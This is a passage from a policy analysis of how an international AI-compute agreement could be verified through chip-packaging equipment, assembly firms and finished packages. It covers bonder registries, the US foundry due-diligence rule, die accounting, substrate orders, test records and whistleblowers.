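This targeted search finds nothing if the misused machines are not on FC-BGA lines. It is still the better choice as long as inspectors think there is more than about a 30 percent chance that they are. That seems likely at first, because those lines already have the other equipment and the experienced staff. But a violator who knows where inspectors look has a reason to set up in a former phone-chip plant or a rented warehouse, so inspectors would need to keep making some random checks elsewhere.

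Inspectors visit sites, and a violator would probably keep all three machines on one line, so visiting a random 10 percent of sites would have only a 10 percent chance of finding them. But there are only 100 to 250 flip-chip sites, so a well-funded inspectorate could visit every known one each year.

Timing is harder to deal with because one bonder can place 20,000 large dies in about 100 hours. An inspector who comes on one random day of the year has roughly a 1 percent chance of arriving during those hours. If the preparation and trial runs take two months and leave visible signs, the chance of arriving in time to see them is about 16 percent. Otherwise, inspectors would have to rely on the machine's logs of what it placed and when, which the owner controls.

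These calculations apply only to listed machines. If the registry missed 0.1 percent of the fleet by accident, there would be only a 0.3 percent chance that one of three randomly chosen machines was missing from it. But anyone planning to break the agreement would look for a machine that isn't registered rather than choose at random, and the five unlisted machines in the world would be enough to meet that demand.

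Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a violation needs so little computing power that a policy stops working. The same idea applies to machines. A registry that covered 99 percent of 5,000 bonders would miss 50, so it would be very effective if a violation took 500. If a violation takes three, even a registry that is 99.9 percent complete isn't sufficient, because it would still miss five.

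### Could better records close the gaps?

A few companies made most of the machines, which is the main reason to think a registry could get close to complete. Besi is probably the largest, and it owns the Datacon and Esec brands found on many used machines. If the largest makers handed over their shipping records, the registry could start with a serial number and first buyer for most of the bonders sold in the past fifteen years.

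Those records would be out of date for many older machines. If a few hundred bonders change hands each year, owners have resold a few thousand in the past decade, and some of the sellers and dealers no longer exist. Declarations by current owners would correct most of these entries.

Comparing the two lists would also show roughly how many machines were missing from both. Suppose the makers' list has 4,000 machines, the owners' list has 4,500, and 3,700 are on both. If the two lists have independent gaps, the total is about

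4,000 × 4,500 ÷ 3,700 ≈ 4,865.

The two lists combined have 4,800 machines, and judging by their overlap, about 65 more are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the gaps in the two lists are independent, which they wouldn't be in a bonder registry. A 2005 machine that passed through a bankrupt dealer to a small workshop is likely to be missing from both lists, and so is one that somebody has deliberately hidden. The real number missing would probably be higher than 65, which is already far too many.

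Governments could avoid the problem of old records by registering only new machines. This would be cheap, because each maker would send in a serial number and an address with every sale, but coverage would grow slowly. If bonders last twelve years and sales stay steady, the registry would cover about 42 percent of the fleet after five years, and a few old machines would still be running after twenty. That delay would be acceptable in an agreement meant to last for decades, but too long for one meant to stop a violation in the next few years.

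Restricting service is a more promising way to find old machines. If makers refused to supply parts, calibration or software for unregistered machines, owners of ordinary production lines would have a strong reason to register. The 2024 rule already contains a weak version of this policy, under which exporters should be suspicious of requests to service equipment whose license history is uncertain. But a violator with a short job might never contact the maker, especially if it had a second used bonder to take parts from.

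Chinese toolmakers would leave a gap in the registry mainly if China stayed out of the agreement. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, China helps lead the coalition, so its toolmakers would report as Besi would. If China didn't join, its companies could supply bonders to anyone, and the shortage of foreign equipment is already pushing Chinese buyers toward them. A government could also have a few machines built without reporting them. A bonder is mostly motors, cameras and precise mechanical parts, and a state that could make advanced dies in secret could surely make a machine to place them.

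Companies would object that the registry exposed their secrets. The number of bonders at a site suggests how much it can produce, and a recent purchase may reveal a new customer. The objection has merit, but ASE already publishes how many wire bonders and testers it has, and an inspectorate could keep individual entries confidential. It would be harder to persuade Chinese and American companies to trust the same inspectorate.

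Better records don't help distinguish innocent uses from forbidden ones that look the same. A perfect registry would show that a bonder was in Penang, in working order and held by a reputable company, but not whether the dies it was bonding were for network switches or AI processors. An assembly house could therefore break the agreement with machines it had registered correctly.

### Chemical plants, pill presses and machine tools

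The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most ambitious attempt governments have made to keep track of ordinary equipment. It covers chemicals with known weapons uses and thousands of ordinary plants that someone could convert to make them. Each year, governments declare sites that made more than 200 tonnes of common organic chemicals. For chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are more useful for weapons, the threshold is 30 tonnes at a single plant. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit a sample of the declared sites, chosen partly at random, with weights for geography and for what they know about each site.

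Governments have declared more than 4,000 of these ordinary plants, and in a typical year before the pandemic the OPCW inspected about 170, or roughly 4 percent. By the formula above, a single misused plant would have a 4 percent chance of a visit in any year and about a one in three chance over ten years. The OPCW made about 240 industrial inspections a year in total, including those at plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. Visiting every flip-chip site annually would take a similar number of inspections, so the workload would be realistic for an international body.

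The rules for these visits would work poorly for bonders. The convention gives governments five days' notice of an inspection at an ordinary plant and limits the inspection to 24 hours. In five days, a bonder could finish 20,000 processors and go back to placing network chips. Inspectors would then find little evidence beyond the bonder's logs and any dies or packages still in the building, whereas chemical production can leave residues to sample.

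The convention's worst known failure was in Syria, where the government lied about its chemical weapons program. Syria joined in 2013 and declared 27 sites connected with chemical weapons, but after the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there might be more than 100. The case shows how incomplete a declaration can be when a country wants to hide something. It doesn't show that sampling commercial plants is useless, because these sites were part of a military program and not ordinary factories. The convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site, but none did so in its first 25 years. A bonder registry would need a similar power to find unlisted machines, and governments might be just as reluctant to use it.

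American rules on pill presses are a closer match for the used-machine trade. Drug companies and vitamin makers use the presses legally, and traffickers use them to make counterfeit pills. Sellers must report each sale to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and importers must report a shipment at least 15 days before it arrives. Buyers don't have to register, and the DEA has no census of the presses already in the country. A registry of new bonder sales would look roughly like this if nobody collected declarations from owners.

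The reporting rules have not kept pill presses away from traffickers. The DEA has described sellers shipping presses in pieces or under false labels to avoid attention. In 2024, eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle government claims, which it didn't admit, that it had broken the reporting and record-keeping rules for thousands of presses sold on its site. The DEA seized more than 60 million counterfeit pills containing fentanyl that year, although many came from Mexico, where American reporting rules don't apply.

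A production bonder would be easier to track than a pill press, which can cost under $1,000 and fit on a table. Far fewer companies sell bonders, and far fewer people know how to use them. But the pill-press rules failed to deal with online resale, false descriptions and machines already in private hands, and a bonder registry would also be weak against these problems.

Some makers of machine tools, including DMG Mori and Mazak, fit certain models with a sensor that detects when the machine has been moved. The machine then will not run until the maker unlocks it, which gives the maker a chance to check the new owner and location. Japanese companies adopted this system largely because of export controls, since the most accurate machine tools can make parts for missiles and uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

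There seems to be no public figure for how many machine tools have these locks or how often the locks work. They clearly don't always work. Independent repair firms advertise that they can remove the locks, and investigators have found Japanese and German machine tools in Russian arms factories despite sanctions. Some of those machines may have been too old to have a lock, or may have arrived before the sanctions.

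A similar lock would suit new bonders fairly well, since a careful owner would want the maker to recalibrate them after a move anyway. It would make secret resale harder and keep the registry's locations up to date without relying on the owner's honesty. It wouldn't affect the thousands of bonders already in use unless their owners agreed to a refit, and it would do nothing about an FC-BGA line that switched to AI processors without moving any machines.

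## Can watching assembly firms and finished packages do what counting machines cannot?

Watching assembly firms and finished packages can reveal some of what counting machines cannot. A registry of bonders can't show which dies each machine is placing, but the assembly firm knows a good deal about them, and anyone who opens a finished package can measure the die inside. Watching firms and packages is therefore more useful than counting machines, though much of the advantage disappears when the dies come from a fab that doesn't cooperate with inspectors.

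The United States has tried a version of this since January 2025, through the due-diligence rule that created its list of approved assembly firms. The rule followed a case in which Huawei obtained TSMC dies through another company.

### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of American export controls. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the US government put it on a trade blacklist three months later.

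John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had used Sophgo as a front company and obtained "millions" of Ascend dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Moolenaar was arguing for stricter enforcement, but analysts at two American think tanks, CSIS and RAND, had estimated in 2025 that the number was between two and three million. That is more than the roughly one million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced worldwide.

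Moolenaar's letter describes the dies as unpackaged when TSMC exported them, so somebody else mounted them. Because the Ascend 910B has HBM, an ordinary flip-chip line wouldn't have been enough to package it. Even so, a perfect registry of bonders would not have exposed the diversion unless an inspector at the assembly plant had recognized the dies. The evidence came from a finished product, and by then Huawei already had its dies.

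### The presumption against advanced dies

Under American guidance before 2025, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that this was too lenient, because a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal limit on performance. It also warned that a customer could order a die just under the threshold and then hire an OSAT to build it into a package above the limit. The foundry would never see the final product. It might also be unable to check the design, since contracts can bar it from analyzing a customer's files and performance is hard to judge from a design file.

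The bureau therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or OSAT wants to export a logic die made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a finer one, officials presume that it is a restricted AI chip for data centers, which needs a license. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is on a list of 33 approved companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, or has a temporary status called "authorized".
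- The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package passes a transistor test.
- An approved OSAT packages the die and makes the same attestation.

To pass the test, the whole package must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a package without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The bureau's explanation doesn't mention 2028, when the limit of 35 billion presumably still applies.)

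Nobody has to count the transistors. The exporter multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimeter, and adds up the dies in the package. A die of 300 square millimeters, on a process that fits 90 million transistors in each, would have

300 × 90 million = 27 billion transistors,

which is just under the limit. The densities in the table are rough assumptions for each generation of process. A full-size die is 858 square millimeters.

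| Process | Assumed density, per mm² | Estimate for a full-size die | Die area that reaches 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 30 million | 26 billion | 1,000 mm² |
| 7 nm | 90 million | 77 billion | 333 mm² |
| 5 nm | 140 million | 120 billion | 214 mm² |

This test works well for modern processes. The same method gives about 105 billion transistors for the 750-square-millimeter die in Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. A similar chip from an unknown designer would therefore fail by a wide margin, but an inspector who looked only for HBM would pass it because it has none.

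The transistor test is weak for chips made on older processes. Even a full-size 14-nanometer die passes, so the first Groq chip would have passed, although it could do more than a third as many eight-bit operations a second as an H100. The American performance score multiplies trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. That gives the Groq chip 750 × 8 = 6,000, which is above the main limit of 4,800 set for data-center chips in 2023. Passing the transistor test only removes the presumption, so the chip would still need a license, but the foundry would have to learn its real performance some other way.

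A designer could also divide a processor among several packages, each with fewer than 30 billion transistors, and connect them on a circuit board. The links would be slower than those inside a single package, but fast enough for many kinds of AI work.

A package containing HBM can also pass the test if its logic die is small enough. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers were getting HBM by importing packages that combined it with a cheap logic die, then unsoldering the memory. A package that passes inspection may therefore not be the final product.

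### Twenty-four firms and no machines

The list of approved OSATs began with 24 companies, compared with more than 300 in SEMI's census of packaging and test firms. Some of the 24 are foundries or chipmakers, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel. ASE, Amkor and Powertech are on the list, but King Yuan and ChipMOS, two of the ten largest OSATs, were not on it originally. The list still had 24 companies in November 2026, according to the ETNews article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), so the bureau has probably not added any.

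Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't join because, according to the bureau, they could face "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. The rule excludes all four mainland Chinese firms among the ten largest OSATs.

They can still package advanced dies, because the presumption doesn't apply when the designer is approved, whoever does the packaging. AMD is an approved designer, so Tongfu can presumably keep packaging AMD's processors on AMD's attestation, subject to other export rules. The list shows whose attestations the United States will accept, but it is a poor guide to where advanced dies go.

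An OSAT that applies to join must describe its ownership and record-keeping, and officials may want to visit before they approve it. It must report any important changes afterward. The bureau's description of the process doesn't mention declaring bonders or reporting how many packages of each kind the firm makes.

Foundries do have to report some quantities. For each designer with authorized status, the foundry must tell the bureau every quarter which restricted or presumed-restricted chips it sold and how many. It must also complete a vetting form that covers warning signs such as a customer who seems to be overpaying or a freight company listed as the final destination. But these reports don't cover approved designers, who include the largest makers of AI chips. The bureau's trust in those companies may be reasonable for export controls, but a treaty that limited everyone's computing power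 would need their numbers too.

### The rule in late 2026

It has been unclear whether the due-diligence rule is in force. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader chip-licensing system issued the same month as the due-diligence rule. Tom's Hardware reports that the announcement covered the due-diligence rule as well. In his letter, Moolenaar makes the narrower complaint that the announcement left it uncertain whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

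The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) states that the due-diligence rule "remains in effect". This is more convincing because the bureau amended the rule in April 2026 and again in November, which it would have had little reason to do if it had abandoned the rule.

The April change concerned authorized status, which lets designers in Taiwan and many allied countries avoid the presumption if their foundries report on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer can keep the status for only 180 days after applying for full approval. The bureau expected the extra time to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

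The second change was stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, gives designers in countries that face a license requirement for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. It also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule. In June, two senators had asked the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

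이 explains that attestations by foundries and OSATs no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. They now need approval as designers, or a license. 이 says the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia, splitting a design into parts below the transistor limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

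In effect, the bureau has decided that when it distrusts the customer, an approved OSAT's assurance is not enough. That seems right, since an OSAT can estimate the transistors in one package but cannot see what the customer does with a thousand packages. The details could still change, because the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

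No public penalty under the due-diligence rule seems to exist yet. The recent cases that Miller & Chevalier describe all fall under other rules. They include penalties of $140 million for the design-software company Cadence and about $252 million for the toolmaker Applied Materials. In a third case, Bosch paid about $36 million after supplying Huawei with sensors and software, which the bureau blamed partly on a compliance team without enough expertise. An honest OSAT with a similarly weak compliance team could sign a false attestation by mistake.

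Congress has noticed the lack of enforcement. Before Moolenaar's August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren had demanded information about what she called a failure to enforce the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The bureau received $44 million more for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and has asked for another $215 million for 2027. Miller & Chevalier write that the 2027 increase would more than double the enforcement team and add specialized engineers, who would be particularly useful for checking attestations about packages.

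### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade group for American chipmakers, sent the bureau a list of objections in March 2025. The group has an interest in lighter rules, but some of its objections concern practical problems that would arise under any treaty.

One problem is timing. If a designer has no special status, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the dies. No package exists yet, so the OSAT can only attest to a plan. The association asked the bureau to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSATs. A better solution might be to keep the first attestation and add a second when the packages are finished, stating how many there are and what they contain.

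The association also pointed out that companies that only test chips can't verify a transistor count, although the rule lets them apply for approval. It asked for approval to depend on packaging or design work instead. Several of the 24, including Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, are mainly testing companies.

In another objection, the association wanted the bureau to exclude from the count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only make manufacturing more even. The formula seems to include them automatically because it multiplies the whole die area by the density of the process. Excluding them would make the estimate more accurate, but the exporter would then have to rely on the designer for the number, and much of the rule's purpose was to avoid that reliance.

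Some of the requested exemptions pose little risk. A foundry's own test chips come back to it after packaging, and most chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors are also a small risk if they have neither HBM nor fast links to other dies, as the association proposed.

The request about prototypes is more worrying. Foundries often put several customers' designs on one wafer to share the cost, and the association wanted an exemption for these. As a fallback, it suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each customer. If the dies were full-size AI processors half as fast as an H100, 600 of them would equal 300 H100s, nearly 19 times the limit on unsupervised clusters in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Prototype dies are usually much smaller, so an exemption that also limited die area would be safer.

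The bureau doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Its April amendment changed only the deadline, and the November one made the rule stricter.

### Matching dies against packages

A treaty could go further than the American rule by keeping an account of every advanced die. Foundries would report the dies they sent to each assembly firm, and the firm would report what became of them:

missing dies = dies received − good packages − failures − dies still in stock.

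Nuclear inspectors do much the same with uranium and plutonium, which they have to weigh or measure. Dies are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly.

This would catch a firm that took dies from a legitimate order and packaged them for somebody else. The obvious way to hide the theft is to report working packages as failures. Suppose a firm receives a million dies and turns 990,000 into working packages, but reports only 970,000. A yield of 97 percent wouldn't look strange for a large processor, and the firm would have 20,000 working processors to sell secretly.

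Inspectors could respond by asking to see all 30,000 supposed failures. They would find only 10,000, unless the firm had made fakes from dummy dies. Many processors carry a unique number, written into the die when the foundry tests it, and checking some of these numbers would make fakes harder to pass off. Inspectors could then watch the failures being destroyed, so that no one could count them twice.

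The account has to start with every die on the wafer, including those that fail the wafer test. If 70 percent of a million dies pass, 300,000 fail. Some of these have only a few faulty circuits. Chipmakers routinely switch off such circuits and sell the chip as a slower model, so a hidden AI project could also switch them off and use the chip.

Matching the number of dies to the number of packages does not help if the customer has lied about the design. If a foundry makes a million AI dies that its customer describes as network chips, and a million packages come back, the counts still match. Sophgo's orders could have passed such a check unless somebody had also traced the packages to their buyer. The transistor estimate is useful here because the foundry has to look at the size of the die, whatever the customer calls it.

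### Orders for large substrates

Every package needs its own substrate, so inspectors could compare the number of dies with a separate count of substrates delivered. A firm that had secretly packaged 20,000 processors would have had to obtain at least 20,000 substrates with matching pads.

The substrate maker also sees the design early, since the first order comes months before production. The drawing shows the outline of the die and the position of every bump. An inspectorate could require substrate makers to report any new design for a die larger than, say, 400 square millimeters, which might expose a converted line before it placed any real dies. A new buyer is also more likely to attract attention while large substrates are scarce.

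The drawing wouldn't reliably show what the die does. A big network switch chip also needs a large substrate with thousands of power and data connections, so a company packaging AI chips could plausibly claim to be packaging switch chips. Inspectors could ask to see the finished product, but they would have to do so for many innocent companies.

Diverted dies of an existing design are harder to spot. A firm packaging a million processors could order 2 percent more substrates than it needed and call the extra an allowance for scrap. The extra substrates would be enough for 20,000 secret packages, without a new design or a new customer. Inspectors would have to count failed packages and leftover substrates as carefully as dies.

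### Test records and opened packages

A commercial tester records whether each processor works, and usually its speed and power draw. The test program also has to exercise the main circuits, so an engineer who read it could probably tell an AI processor from a switch chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association is right that a test company can't confirm a transistor count, but the test company is better placed than the packager to judge performance, which is what the law limits.

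Test records could also expose false yields. If a firm reported 30,000 failures but its testers had logged only 10,000, it would have to explain the other 20,000. However, the firm owns the testers and could alter the logs, and designers guard their test programs closely. Sending records to the inspectorate as each batch finishes would leave less time to alter them, but would still miss a buyer who skipped commercial testing and tried each processor on a simple board.

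Opening packages avoids relying on the firm's records. An X-ray can show the outline of the dies without damaging the package, and a laboratory that removes the lid can measure them exactly and often identify the fab. Suppose 1 percent of the packages in a shipment contain something other than the declared die. If inspectors examine *n* packages at random,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

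If one package in a hundred is false, inspectors who examine 300 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false package. If only one in a thousand is false, they need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance, which is realistic with X-rays but expensive if each check destroys a processor.

Inspecting finished packages works only if inspectors can get them. TechInsights could take apart an Ascend 910B because Huawei was selling it. A group that moved its processors straight from the assembly plant to a hidden data center would leave no samples on the market.

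### Insiders

Employees could reveal a secret run that has left no trace in the records. Their reports also help with timing, a serious problem for random inspections, because someone on the line knows which week the work will happen.

Suppose 50 people know about a violation and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. With 20 people, it is 33 percent. The decisions are not actually independent, since a company can choose loyal staff or frighten everyone at once. Still, large violations should be harder to keep quiet than small ones.

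Many of the people involved wouldn't know they had anything to report, because bonder operators see only a large die with a code name. The engineers who design the chip, write its test program or install it in a data center are more likely to know what it is for. An agreement should therefore tell assembly workers which facts to report, such as a large die with no named customer or a batch missing from the official records.

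Paying people to report export violations may help. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would give them a share of the resulting fines. But that is a weak incentive for someone working on a government's secret project, who might go to prison for speaking. In the Huawei case, the public evidence came from a laboratory, and no employee of Sophgo or the assembly firms is known to have come forward.

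### Dies from a fab outside the regime

All of this becomes harder if the dies come from a fab that the monitoring doesn't cover. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes 7-nanometer Ascend dies for Huawei, and Chinese firms can package them without seeking American approval. Officials get no counts of those dies or packages under the due-diligence rule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would include China, so treaty inspectors would have access to SMIC, but the same gap would exist for any advanced fab in a country that refused to join.

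| Source of evidence | What it can still do if an outside fab makes the dies |
|---|---|
| OSAT attestations | Identify large dies, if an honest member OSAT packages them |
| Matching dies and packages | Almost nothing, because nobody reports the dies shipped |
| Substrate orders | Reveal the project, if it buys from a member supplier |
| Test records | Reveal performance, if a member firm does the testing |
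| Opened packages | Identify the die and often the fab, if inspectors can get a sample |
| Insiders | Reveal almost anything, but at greater personal risk |

Substrates may be the most useful of these against an outside fab. A country could have its own fab and assembly plants but still import the best large substrates, or the glass cloth and resin film inside them. If it could make those materials too, or accept lower yields with poorer ones, inspectors would have to rely on insiders, intelligence and whatever packages reached the open market.

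The quantities are discouragingly small. At 60 full-size dies per wafer and a yield of 50 percent, 20,000 working dies take about 670 wafers. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month starts that many in a day.
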